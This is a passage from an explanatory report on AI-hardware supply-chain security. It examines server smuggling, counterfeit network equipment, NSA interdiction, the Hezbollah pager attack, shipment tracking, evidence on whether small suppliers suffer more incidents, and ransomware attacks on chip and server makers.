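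An American case appears to involve a much smaller firm. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, over exports to China of servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Lui has been indicted for conspiring to break export-control law, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money, but has not been convicted.

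Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Lui's company, EarthMade Computer, allegedly bought the servers in 2023 and 2024, used false documents naming permitted customers, and shipped the servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. One order was for 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. EarthMade's headcount is not public, but when Kovar phoned the company, a recorded greeting asked callers to leave a message for "Greg".

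The largest of these schemes by value allegedly involved a co-founder of Supermicro, a large company. About six months before Lui's arrest, American prosecutors charged the co-founder, an employee and a contractor over servers worth $2.5 billion, about eight times the sum in the Lui case. They allege that the servers went to another company for repackaging and then on to China.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million NVIDIA H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Even the low end of that range far exceeds the number of chips in the Taiwanese case. Diversion mainly harms the government whose export controls it evades, and the servers themselves may have nothing wrong with them. It matters to other buyers because it shows how easily false papers can hide a server's real destination, and because diverted servers can later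 be resold without a reliable history.

### Shortages, unofficial sellers and counterfeits

Buyers are most likely to get counterfeits when they buy outside the official sales channel, and shortages give them a reason to do so. An authorised distributor may quote a wait of several months for a part that an independent broker has in stock. An operator loses money every week that a new building stands idle without that part, so it may become willing to buy from an unfamiliar seller. Export controls put Chinese buyers under similar pressure, because they can't get the best chips officially at all.

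Much of what brokers sell is legitimate, such as surplus stock, cancelled orders and used equipment, but stolen and counterfeit goods can enter the same market. Buyers often can't trace a part back beyond the broker, so they may be unable to tell from the paperwork whether it is legitimate, stolen or counterfeit.

The best-documented counterfeiting case involves Cisco network equipment. Onur Aksoy of Miami ran at least 19 companies, about 15 Amazon shops and at least 10 eBay shops, according to the Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024). These businesses imported tens of thousands of devices from China and Hong Kong and took in more than $100 million. Most were older Cisco models, some of them discarded, that counterfeiters had altered to pass as newer, more expensive ones. The counterfeiters added pirated software, fake labels and boxes,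 and components that bypassed Cisco's hardware authenticity check.

Many of the devices malfunctioned or failed. Hospitals and schools bought them, and investigators found them in classified information systems and systems supporting American fighter jets. The motive was profit, and prosecutors did not allege spying. But a seller who can get an altered device into a classified system could be very useful to a spy.

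The authorities and Cisco knew about the trade for years before it ended. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022, and Cisco sent Aksoy seven letters demanding that he stop the sales. He answered customs under a false name, used fake delivery addresses, and had a lawyer send Cisco forged documents. He pleaded guilty in 2023 and received a six-and-a-half-year sentence in 2024. Splitting an order between several of the shops would not have protected a customer, because Aksoy ran them all.

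In January 2025, the German technology site heise reported that retailers had sold used Seagate data-centre hard drives as new after someone had reset their usage counters. Later that year, Seagate and Malaysian officials raided a warehouse near Kuala Lumpur and found about 700 relabelled drives.

There is much less public evidence of counterfeit AI servers. The smuggling cases of 2026 concern genuine machines, and Stan points out that the Taiwanese charges include no counterfeit hardware. Customers would also quickly notice an old chip with a new label, because it would run slowly. Used chips sold as new are a more realistic danger, as are fakes of cheaper parts such as cables, drives and network cards.

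### Interdiction

In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an article from an internal newsletter of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Edward Snowden had leaked it. The article, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), describes how the agency intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment being shipped to its targets. Staff took the packages to a secret location, installed beacons that would later contact the agency, repacked the equipment and sent it on. A photograph shows the team working on a Cisco router, according to Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014).

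One beacon made contact after several months and gave the NSA a way into the device and the surrounding network. The senior NSA official who wrote the article ranks these operations among the most productive of the agency's hacking unit. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the alleged Supermicro implants, because it comes from the people who did the tampering and includes photographs.

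Maass's *Core Secrets* notes that the newsletter article does not explain how the agency got hold of the packages. The agency might have had help from a carrier, a customs office or an agent in a warehouse, so the size of the firm that lost custody is unknown. The manufacturer, Cisco, was large, with about 70,000 employees in 2010, and nothing in the article suggests that it took part. In 2015, a Cisco security executive said that the company had begun to ship some sensitive customers' equipment to unrelated addresses, so that an interceptor would not know which boxes to open. Hiding the buyer's identity this way works equally well with a small carrier or a large one.

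### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded across Lebanon, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to Reuters' *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers* (2024). Two former agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later described the operation in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*.

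The former agents say that Mossad manufactured the pagers itself and sold them through shell companies, so this was not interdiction. It was not ordinary counterfeiting either, because Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese pager maker, had licensed its name. The company told Fortune (2024) that it had no part in the design or manufacture, but its chairman put the model on the company's website.

Reporters who visited the Budapest address of BAC Consulting, the company that signed the licence, found only a sheet of paper with the company's name on a glass door, according to Proto Thema (2024). Its chief executive said the company was only an intermediary. The German broadcaster DW cites a Hungarian report that a Bulgarian firm, Norta Global, was behind the deal, so each company's exact role remains unclear.

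Hezbollah had procedures for vetting products, and it put the pagers through airport security scanners, which found nothing. The attackers had prepared for such checks with online shops, a promotional video and forum posts praising the battery. A former Israeli intelligence officer told Reuters that a buyer who looks must "find something". Hezbollah had dealt with the saleswoman before, and the former agents say she didn't know whom she was working for.

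Some checks might still have exposed the plot. One website advertising the pagers belonged to a supposed Hong Kong company that was not in the city's company register. Asking Gold Apollo about the licence would not have helped, because the licence was genuine. Hezbollah needed to find out who owned the intermediary and who actually made the pagers, and to visit the factory.

### Tracking a shipment

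A tracking device can reveal a wrong turn or a long stop while there is still time to act. In the Oakland theft, investigators could follow the truck through several stops but still lost it. Thieves can manipulate satellite positioning signals, and some may attack the guards. A freight security consultant described two cases in California in which drivers rammed the cars escorting trucks of AI equipment, and the trucks then disappeared. Wired, which first reported these cases, could not independently verify them, although two other industry sources had heard of such attacks.

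Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had also used trackers against smuggling, secretly placing them in some high-risk shipments of AI servers, sometimes inside the packaging or the servers themselves. Hidden trackers help because a smuggler controls the paperwork but may not know about the device.

In December 2025, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to exchange messages with a distant computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply returns within 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai could not reply to a computer in Dallas quickly enough to pass for one in Texas. The method works only while the chip is running and connected, so it can't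 find a stolen chip in a crate.

Neither kind of tracking shows whether anyone has opened the server. An unexplained six-hour stop is a good reason to inspect it, but an attacker could wait and tamper with it during a scheduled overnight stop in a warehouse.

### How large the firms were

These cases show how firms of different sizes became involved. They came to light through prosecutions, leaks and journalism, so they can't be used to compare how often small and large firms fail.

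The front companies were small because the attackers had created them. A rule against suppliers with fewer than 250 staff would have excluded BAC Consulting, and probably Aksoy's companies and EarthMade. But the rule would also exclude every honest small distributor, and an attacker with a government's budget could respond by buying an established company or selling through one. Aksoy already sold through Amazon, one of the world's largest companies.

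Checking identity and ownership addresses the problem more directly. Aksoy's customers could have asked Cisco whether the shop was an authorised seller. A warehouse can confirm a driver's job by calling the trucking company on a number from an official register instead of the one in the booking email. A buyer dealing with an unfamiliar intermediary needs to know who owns it, how long it has traded, and where its goods come from.

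Such checks do little against a trusted insider. In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors accuse a person who worked for NVIDIA of authorising the chips' release, and the $2.5 billion American case involves a co-founder of Supermicro. If the charges are true, the smugglers had help from insiders at large, well-known firms, and the insiders' approval made the false papers easier to believe.

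## Whether small suppliers are less secure than large ones

Security ratings, incident databases and insurance claims offer some evidence on whether small or large suppliers have security failures more often. Nearly all of it covers companies in general rather than makers of AI hardware, and most of it measures company size by revenue rather than number of staff.

### The argument against small suppliers

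Much of the cost of good security is fixed. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five full-time staff once holidays and sickness are included. Five people are 10% of a 50-person company but only 0.05% of a 10,000-person company. The small company is more likely to have a single administrator who runs the computers and handles security in whatever time is left. It will probably also have less money to pay for forensic help and new equipment after an attack, or to cover weeks of lost sales.

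A small supplier may have information about its customers, or access to their systems, that an attacker wants. A connector maker has drawings of an unreleased server, a cooling contractor may have remote access to a data centre's pumps, and a firmware firm's code runs inside its customers' machines. An attacker who can't get past a cloud company's defences can try to break into one of its suppliers instead.

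In a World Economic Forum survey cited in Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), 65 percent of large companies called third-party and supply-chain vulnerabilities their greatest cyber challenge, up from 54 percent a year earlier. Their concern has some basis. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) found that attacks through trusted relationships, such as a service provider's access to its customer's network, fall disproportionately on larger organisations, which have more suppliers.

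The argument against small suppliers holds only if they have weaker defences, suffer more incidents, or do their customers more harm per incident. One doesn't necessarily imply the others. A supplier with weak defences may never be breached, and one with strong defences may attract so many attackers that some get in.

### Defences

Small organisations face many of the same threats as others, often with fewer resources, according to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecommunications company Verizon. Some security costs are fixed, so they take up a larger share of a small budget. But a small budget doesn't show how good a company's defences are, because a small company also has fewer systems to protect.

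Security ratings are meant to measure the defences themselves. A rating company collects what it can learn about a firm's systems and turns it into a score. Insurers use such scores to set prices. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size*, published by the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research in September 2025, uses scores for thousands of companies in eight sectors, generated by the models of CyberCube, a commercial firm.

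In every sector, exposure to attack rose with revenue. On a second score, which combines a company's preparedness with its susceptibility to attack, very small companies did fairly well, those with revenue of $1 million to $10 million did worst, and the largest did best.

The Office of Financial Research calls the companies at the bottom of the U "mid-size", but most buyers would call them small. If each employee brings in $200,000 of revenue, they have between 5 and 50 staff. A specialist hardware supplier with 150 staff would probably be past the bottom of the U, but still well below the largest companies.

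Attackers tend to leave the very smallest companies alone because their data would bring little ransom. This raises these companies' combined scores, so their good scores are not evidence of strong defences. A tiny supplier of AI hardware may not be protected in the same way, because a spy could want its customers' designs even if its own records are worth little to a criminal.

The Cyentia Institute's *Balancing Third-Party Risk* compares the security of buyers and their suppliers in more than 50,000 business relationships, using assessments from RiskRecon, a Mastercard company that sells security ratings. The supplier had the worse security in only about 30 percent of these relationships, even though the typical buyer was larger than its suppliers. If small companies were usually less secure, that share should have been more than half.

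This result counts against judging a supplier's security by its size, but the published findings do not separate small suppliers from large ones, so small firms may still make up most of the weak 30 percent. RiskRecon also assesses mainly what is visible from the internet, which reveals little about security on a factory floor or about who can sign a firmware release.

Individual suppliers differed greatly. High-risk suppliers had 4.5 times as many critical flaws per system as the firms they served. The Cyentia Institute calculates that a buyer who chose 50 of the least secure suppliers would have 30 times the risk exposure of one who chose 50 with high standards. A buyer can therefore gain much more by measuring a supplier's security than by guessing it from headcount.

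### How often incidents happen

Most victims of cyber incidents are small, but so are most companies. By the official count, small businesses make up 99.9 percent of all businesses in the United States, so they would suffer nearly all the incidents there even if size made no difference to the risk.

Several widely quoted figures are not adjusted for this. Verizon found that about 96 percent of ransomware victims of known size had fewer than 1,000 staff, but such companies make up an even larger share of all businesses. In NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study*, which covers 10,402 insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, companies with revenue under $50 million made 41 percent of the claims. Without the number of companies insured in each group, that percentage can't show which group is at greater risk.

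The Cyentia Institute does adjust for the number of companies. Its study, sponsored by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, covers 2008 to 2024 and uses a database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents from the data company Zywave. The table gives two measures of how incidents vary with company size.

| Annual revenue | Incidents relative to number of companies | Modelled chance of at least one incident in a year, relative to the median |
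|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 32 | 1.20 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 77 | 2.49 |
| Over $100 billion | 620 | 3.46 |

The figure of 620 makes sense if it compares the largest companies' share of incidents with their share of companies. Companies with revenue above $100 billion would then appear in the database 620 times as often as expected from their share of companies, and about 1,170 times as often as the smallest companies (620 ÷ 0.53). The study instead describes the figure as the number of incidents divided by the number of companies, which would mean 620 incidents a year for each of the largest companies. That is impossible because the database gains only about 12,000 incidents a year, and 20 companies at that rate would exceed the total.

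The difference is much smaller in the modelled probabilities, where the largest companies are about six times as likely as the smallest to have an incident in a given year (3.46 ÷ 0.60). One reason is that a company with ten incidents counts ten times in the first column but only once in the second. Another is that the model includes only companies with an incident on record. This leaves out the many small firms that have never had one, so the model overstates the risk for small firms in general.

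Risk per company probably differs by a factor of between six and 1,170. That range is very wide, but on both measures the smallest companies have the lowest risk and the largest have the highest, whereas the argument against small suppliers depends on the opposite being true.

The gap has been narrowing. In 2009, the multiple was about 3,600 for the largest companies and 0.24 for the smallest. The Cyentia Institute also estimates that the yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled for smaller companies and fallen for the largest, but its summary and main text give different figures. In the summary, the increase applies to companies under $1 billion, and the risk halved for those above $100 billion. In the main text, the increase applies to companies under $100 million, and the risk fell by a third for the largest. The institute can't explain the trend, but suggests that criminals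 may have turned to easier targets or that small firms have put more of their business online than they can defend.

### Insurance claims as a check

Insurers know exactly how many companies they cover, so their claim rates do not depend on guesses about the number of companies, or on whether a newspaper noticed an attack. Chubb, which sells cyber insurance, reports these numbers of claims per 100 policies in 2025:

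| Region | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.39 | 5.22 | 9.95 |
| Europe and UK | 1.58 | 1.51 | 1.75 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 0.29 | 1.34 | 14.22 |

In the United States, "small" means revenue below $100 million and "large" means at least $1 billion. Elsewhere the limits are about $10 million and $500 million.

Large American companies made seven times as many claims per policy as small ones, but large and small European companies claimed at almost the same rate. Chubb attributes the difference largely to lawsuits. American lawyers often sue soon after a breach, or sue over website tracking even when there was no attack, and large companies are the most attractive defendants. Some of the higher claim rate among large American companies therefore reflects legal risk, which matters little to a buyer worried about altered firmware.

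Lawsuits can't be the whole explanation. Chubb calls the legal environment in Australia and New Zealand relatively benign, yet large companies there made almost 50 times as many claims per policy as small ones. The large companies' rate nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025, which may mean that Chubb insures so few of them that a handful of claims can change the rate noticeably.

Insurance data can also be biased. An insurer may turn away applicants with very poor security, so the weakest small firms may not appear in the data, which can make small firms look safer than they are. Large companies usually accept higher deductibles, the part of a loss that they pay themselves, so they may not claim for minor incidents, and this can make them look safer than they are too. Even so, small companies were not much more likely than large ones to make a claim in any of the three regions.

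### Why large companies appear so often

Large companies are more likely to report their incidents. The Zywave database relies on breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and similar records. A listed company may have to tell its investors about an attack, and journalists will cover it. A 40-person machine shop that restores its files from a backup over a weekend may tell nobody. Databases may also assign an incident at a subsidiary to the parent company. The Cyentia Institute suspects this has inflated the figures for holding companies.

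Large companies also have more to attack. Suppose every employee's account has the same 1-in-10,000 chance each year of starting a breach. A company with 100 staff then has about a 1 percent chance of a breach each year (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰), while one with 100,000 staff has a chance of over 99.9 percent. Both companies protect each account equally well, so the larger one's worse breach record would not be evidence of weaker defences.

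Adjusting for size in this way is fair to the large company, but it doesn't show whether an incident at the supplier will affect the goods, designs or deliveries a buyer depends on. A breach at a huge electronics group may involve only a payroll office on another continent, while at a 40-person supplier a single server may hold the payroll, the buyer's drawings and the production schedule.

Based on the modelled probabilities, the smallest companies are about 17 percent as likely to have an incident as the largest (0.60 ÷ 3.46). If every incident at a small supplier reached the buyer, a large supplier would be safer only if fewer than about one in six of its incidents did so. That could well be true of a conglomerate with dozens of divisions, but is less likely for a company with one main product. None of these studies measures how often a supplier's incident reaches its customers, so it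 remains unclear whether small or large suppliers are safer for buyers.

### Breaches that involve a supplier

Verizon's figures on third-party breaches, in which a supplier or its product played a part, may be more relevant to buyers. These made up 48 percent of all breaches in the 2026 report, up from 30 percent the year before. That share had already doubled from 15 percent, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

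Verizon, which also sells security services, compiles the report from cases contributed by almost a hundred organisations. The latest edition covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, with victims in 145 countries. A case counts as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, so the 48 percent doesn't include attacks that stop a supplier's factory without exposing data.

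Three situations count as third-party involvement. The attacker may enter the victim's systems through a flaw or hidden back door in a supplier's product, take the victim's data from a supplier that stores it, or break into a supplier and use its network connection or passwords to reach the victim.

The definition covers much more than careless subcontractors. For example, if a company ignores a firewall security update for a year and attackers then get in through the flaw it would have fixed, that counts as a third-party breach because another company made the firewall, even though the victim could have prevented it. Such cases probably account for some of the recent rise. Attackers first got in through exploited flaws in 31 percent of breaches in the latest report, up from 20 percent. Verizon also collected more data in bulk on large extortion campaigns, in which one weak supplier can lead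 to many victims.

None of this shows how large the suppliers were. Verizon groups breaches by the size of the victim, and counts businesses with fewer than 1,000 staff as small or medium-sized. Its examples of third-party breaches include both small and large suppliers. In 2013, attackers entered the American retailer Target through a small refrigeration contractor's connection, the kind of case that advocates of avoiding small suppliers have in mind. Verizon also mentions SolarWinds and Snowflake, software companies with thousands of staff, whose products or services were involved in breaches at many customers at once.

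The breakdown of victims suggests that small companies are also exposed through their suppliers. Third parties were involved in 55 percent of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, compared with 48 percent overall. For manufacturers of all sizes, Verizon puts the share at 61 percent. A small hardware maker with sound security could still lose a customer's drawings through a flaw in a much larger company's software.

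Weak account security is common among suppliers. Verizon examined suppliers' cloud accounts and found that only 23 percent of the organisations had fully fixed missing or faulty multi-factor authentication, the extra check that makes a stolen password less useful. Fixing half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. These findings are also not broken down by supplier size.

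### Harm to customers

Most figures on the cost of an incident measure the victim's own losses. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026), for instance, reports that the average American claim from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled to about $4.4 million in 2025. That average reflects losses to the companies and their insurers, and doesn't show how much harm the companies' customers suffered.

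Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) comes closer because it separates incidents that began at a supplier from the rest. It analyses 69,683 American insurance claims from January 2019 to October 2025, of which 38,181 led to recorded losses. The data came from CyberAcuView, an organisation founded by large cyber insurers.

The median loss across all types of incident was about $83,000. It was around $141,000 for customers whose hosting or service provider had been compromised by attackers, and $252,666 when the cause was malicious code or a crippling fault in a supplier's software. In the worst 2.5 percent of cases, losses exceeded $12 million in the service-provider group and $100 million in the software group. The software figure is too low because some of these claims had reached the policy limit. Business interruption accounted for half of the two groups' combined losses.

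Supplier incidents therefore cost customers more than the typical incident does, but the study doesn't link a customer's loss to the supplier's size. The number of customers affected depends more on the supplier's market share than on its headcount, as ASPEED's management chips illustrate. An incident at a firm with only three customers can still badly hurt their quarterly results, but a fault in widely used software can stop thousands of companies at once.

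### What small size does predict

The best-supported part of the argument is that small suppliers have more trouble recovering. Verizon reports a median loss of $38,000 for companies with revenue under $25 million and $283,000 for those above $250 million. But in the worst 2.5 percent of cases, the small companies lost more than 7 percent of a year's revenue, while larger ones lost no more than 2 percent. Many manufacturers' profit margins are below 7 percent, so such a loss could wipe out a year's profit.

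These are insured losses, and the full cost can be higher. The Cyentia Institute found that one incident in 20 at companies with revenue under $100 million cost more than $9.1 million. A supplier with $5 million in sales could not survive a loss that size without outside help. Its customers would most likely stop receiving deliveries, which is a loss of availability.

The claim that small suppliers have weaker defences is partly true. Small organisations often have less to spend on security, and security scores are lowest among companies with a few million dollars in revenue. But many suppliers are rated at least as secure as their larger customers. The available evidence does not support the claim that small suppliers are more likely than large ones to suffer an incident, although the risk to small companies is rising.

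These databases can't show whether small suppliers are more likely to deliver altered hardware, because breaking into an office network is different from tampering with a product. In a small firm, though, the same few people may control the email server, the source code and the signing key, so an intruder in the office network might find it easier to reach the firmware. This suspicion is reasonable, but nobody has measured the effect.

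Tampering barely appears in the public record of incidents. The Cyentia Institute tracks "hardware additions" as a method of breaking in, but most of these cases were card skimmers that thieves had attached to payment terminals. Supply-chain compromises, defined narrowly as an attacker altering a product before the customer receives it, always ranked last among the nine methods in its historical data. They ranked third in a separate collection of incidents from 2024 news coverage. The institute suspects that journalists seek out such details more than companies disclose them, so even the overall frequency of tampering is uncertain, let alone how it varies with supplier size.

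## Attacks on hardware suppliers and what each one stopped or exposed

Incident databases seldom record what a supplier's customers lost, but individual cases sometimes show it if the companies involved have published enough detail. The cases here concern makers of chips, chip-making tools, circuit boards and servers. This section also includes one car-parts maker because its failure quickly and visibly stopped a customer's operations.

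Most of the attackers used ransomware, software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. Many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them on a leak site, where they name victims who haven't paid. An attack may therefore stop a supplier's production, expose its secrets, or both.

### Attacks that stopped production

On the evening of 3 August 2018, a virus began to spread through TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan. Two days later, TSMC (2018) blamed a mistake during the installation of software for a new tool, and said the virus spread once staff connected the tool to the network. TSMC's annual report for 2018 added that the new equipment itself carried the malware and that the company's firewalls had failed to contain it. Nobody appears to have aimed the virus at TSMC. The company's chief executive identified it as a variant of WannaCry, ransomware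 that had spread around the world a year earlier.

All the affected tools were running again by 6 August. TSMC initially expected to lose 3 percent of the quarter's revenue. In its quarterly results, TSMC (2018) lowered the estimate to about 2 percent and reported that it had already made up about three quarters of the affected shipments. It recorded a loss of NT$2,596 million (US$85 million), or 1 percent of the quarter's revenue, and said the virus had not compromised any confidential data. TSMC had nearly 50,000 staff at the time, but it has not named the maker of the infected tool, so that supplier's size is unknown.

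Five months later, a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used to print patterns on wafers, contaminated wafers at a TSMC plant. TSMC put the loss at NT$3.4 billion, about 31 percent more than the virus had cost. There is no sign that anyone tampered with the chemical.

Kojima Industries makes cup holders, USB sockets and door pockets for cars. Attackers broke into its network on 26 February 2022, and Kojima later traced the intrusion to a flaw in a subsidiary's remote-access device. After some servers failed, the company shut down all its systems to keep the malware from spreading, according to MarkLines' *Kojima Industries resumes website and e-mail server after system failure*. Its production equipment still worked, but Kojima could no longer communicate properly with Toyota or monitor production, according to Associated Press' *Toyota's Japan production halted over suspected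 cyberattack* (2022).

Toyota stopped all 28 lines at its 14 Japanese plants on 1 March and restarted them the next morning. The stoppage affected about 13,000 vehicles, according to Michigan Public's *Toyota stops production in Japan after a cyberattack* (2022). The Star's *Cybersecurity nightmare in Japan is everyone else's problem too* (2023) gives a rough cost of $37 million. That is about $2,850 per vehicle, far below the price of a car, so the figure is closer to lost profit than lost sales. Toyota may have recovered some of that loss by building the cars later. Kojima needed months to return to roughly its old routines.

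The attack on Kojima quickly became an argument against small suppliers. *Toyota supplier cyberattack shows big vulnerability that small firms bring* (Lies, 2022) quoted security specialists who saw it as evidence that smaller companies are fragile. Kojima was tiny compared with Toyota, but it had well over 1,000 staff, several times the EU's limit of 250 for small and medium-sized companies, so a rule against small suppliers would not have excluded it.

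The most expensive stoppage in chip-making equipment began at a larger company, MKS Instruments, an American firm with about 10,000 staff. It makes vacuum gauges, power supplies and lasers for chip-making machines. MKS discovered ransomware on 3 February 2023 and suspended operations at some of its sites. Two of its three divisions had trouble processing orders, shipping products and servicing equipment. MKS estimated that the attack would reduce its revenue for the quarter by at least $200 million, almost a fifth of the previous quarter's revenue. It has not publicly explained how the attackers got in.

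Two weeks after the attack, Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of chip-manufacturing machines, told investors that an incident at a supplier would cost it $250 million in sales in the coming quarter. It didn't name the supplier, but analysts and the press identified it as MKS. Applied Materials forecast sales of $6.4 billion, nearly 4 percent less than it would have expected without the incident (250 ÷ 6,650). Actual sales were $6.63 billion, which suggests that the damage was smaller than it had feared or that other business made up for it.

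Data I/O, near Seattle, is a small supplier with about 100 staff and annual sales of around $22 million. It makes machines that load firmware and security keys into chips before an assembler mounts them on boards. A ransomware attack on 16 August 2025 interrupted the company's communications, shipping and production. Data I/O warned investors that the costs would probably be material, but no customer has publicly reported a stoppage. Customers who already owned its machines could presumably keep using them, whereas Toyota needed new parts from Kojima every day.

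### Attacks that exposed files

In June 2023, a gang associated with LockBit, then one of the most active ransomware groups, listed TSMC on its leak site and demanded $70 million. TSMC said the attackers had broken into Kinmax, a much smaller Taiwanese company that installs and configures computer systems. Kinmax said the attackers had entered a test environment and taken mainly the default settings it prepared for customers. TSMC reported no effect on its operations or its customers' information, and stopped exchanging data with Kinmax.

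The $70 million demand was probably based on TSMC's wealth rather than the value of the files. The stolen server settings can help someone plan a later attack, but TSMC could cut off the supplier without halting any production lines.

Foxconn, which assembles AI servers and employs hundreds of thousands of people, confirmed two attacks in 2026. The first, in May, hit some of its North American factories, and the company confirmed it after disruptions at the plants, according to Asianet Newsable. *Hackers Claim 11M Files Stolen From Foxconn, Supplier to Apple and Nvidia* (Ticong, 2026) reported that a ransomware group called Nitrogen claimed to have taken 11 million files. The group said the files totaled 8 terabytes. They reportedly included hardware schematics and technical drawings connected with NVIDIA, Intel, AMD, Google and Dell (*Foxconn Confirms Cyberattack*, Manufacturing.net).

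iDrop News' *Foxconn Confirms Cyberattack* reports that journalists who examined a sample found financial documents from Foxconn's Houston site and papers on temperature sensors, integrated circuits and board layouts. The sample makes it likely that some hardware documents leaked, but it does not establish the total amount taken or which customers' most sensitive designs were included. Paying the ransom might not have restored the encrypted files. Cult of Mac cites a warning from the security firm Coveware that a programming error stops Nitrogen's own decryption tool from working.

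The second attack became public when a new group, WhiteArmor, claimed to have stolen 55 gigabytes of data and demanded $15 million. Foxconn confirmed the attack in early December. A spokesperson said there was no sign of encryption, operations were normal, and the financial effect would not be material (Jones, 2026, *Foxconn confirms cyberattack following threat actor breach claim*). The company also said it had secured the hacked servers (Kovacs, 2026, *Foxconn Confirms Server Hack Amid $15 Million Extortion Attempt*).

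WhiteArmor says it took 30,120 files from Foxconn, including employees' identity numbers, supplier information, factory access records and bidding data, according to ThreatRoundup's *Foxconn Confirms Breach as WhiteArmor Demands $15 Million* (2026), which summarises reporting by the security site BleepingComputer. If the claim is accurate, the access records may matter most for hardware security, because they could help someone plan a way into a factory. Foxconn has confirmed the breach, but not what kind of data the attackers took, how much, or how they got in.

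Several other large manufacturers have reported attacks since the start of 2025. Unimicron, a Taiwanese maker of circuit boards and chip substrates, disclosed in February 2025 that ransomware had hit a Chinese subsidiary. A group called Sarcoma claimed to have stolen 377 gigabytes of its data, while Unimicron said the effect on its operations was limited. Advantest, a Japanese company with more than 7,000 staff whose machines test AI chips and their memory, disclosed in February 2026 that an intruder appeared to have deployed ransomware in part of its network. The Indian manufacturer Tata Electronics confirmed an attack after a group called World Leaks published company data. World Leaks steals files and threatens to publish them rather than encrypting them, according to ThaiCERT's *Tata Electronics Confirms Cyberattack After World Leaks Claims Theft*. Such an attack can expose customers'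 secrets without disrupting the factory.

### Attacks that exposed signing keys

While a stolen drawing harms confidentiality, a stolen signing key also threatens integrity because manufacturers use these keys to mark firmware or drivers as genuine. A thief can use one to make altered code look official.

In April 2023, the Taiwanese computer maker MSI, which sells motherboards and servers, confirmed an attack after a gang called Money Message listed it as a victim and demanded $4 million. The gang later published the stolen files. Binarly, a firmware security company, found that they included keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products and keys for Intel Boot Guard, a feature that checks a computer's startup code, for 116 products. The Boot Guard keys are especially hard to replace because manufacturers permanently set the matching check in the hardware. MSI reported no significant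 effect on its finances, but that is weak evidence about the risk to owners of the affected machines.

NVIDIA also lost keys in February 2022, when a group called Lapsus$ broke into its network and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. NVIDIA confirmed the theft of employee passwords and some proprietary information. The group then published two of the company's code-signing certificates. Both had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them, and other criminals soon used them to sign malware. The leak let attackers pass off their own software as NVIDIA's, but it did not alter any NVIDIA product.

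### The Gentlemen's claim about NVIDIA

On 18 November 2026, a ransomware group called The Gentlemen added NVIDIA to its leak site and began a countdown of about ten days. *Hacking Group Says It Breached Nvidia* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the listing contained NVIDIA's logo, stock ticker and revenue, but no files, screenshots or description of any stolen data. Aras Nazarovas, a researcher at the security news site Cybernews, warned that the group had previously exaggerated claims, misidentified victims and reused old data. Nazarovas expected either wrongly attributed data or a small breach.

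NVIDIA has confirmed much less than the group claims. It said it had found no sign of an attack on its own systems, according to *NVIDIA Probes Gentlemen Ransomware Leak-Site Claim* (Ferris, 2026), an article on a small security site. *Nvidia confirms it is investigating possible third-party data breach* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that by 23 November the company had confirmed it was investigating a possible breach at a third party. NVIDIA did not confirm that a breach had happened or name a supplier, so the listing can't count as evidence about suppliers of any size.

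### The confirmed cases compared

The table lists the confirmed cases that have enough detail to compare. Staff numbers are approximate, and "not disclosed" means the company has not published the information.

| Supplier | Staff | Way in | Stopped or taken | Effect on customers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 2018 | Nearly 50,000 | Infected new tool, staff error | Chip production for up to three days | Late shipments, mostly made up within the quarter | $85 million |
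| Kojima, 2022 | Over 1,000 | Subsidiary's remote-access device | Ordering and production systems | Toyota's Japanese plants stopped for a day | About $37 million for Toyota |
| NVIDIA, 2022 | 22,000 | Not disclosed | Passwords, company data, signing certificates | Criminals signed malware as NVIDIA | Not disclosed |
| MKS, 2023 | 10,000 | Not disclosed | Production, orders and shipping | Applied Materials forecast $250 million in lost sales | At least $200 million in revenue |
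| MSI, 2023 | Thousands | Not disclosed | Source code and signing keys | Lasting risk of forged firmware | Not significant, according to MSI |
| Kinmax, 2023 | Far fewer than TSMC | Test environment | Default system settings | TSMC stopped sharing data | Not disclosed |
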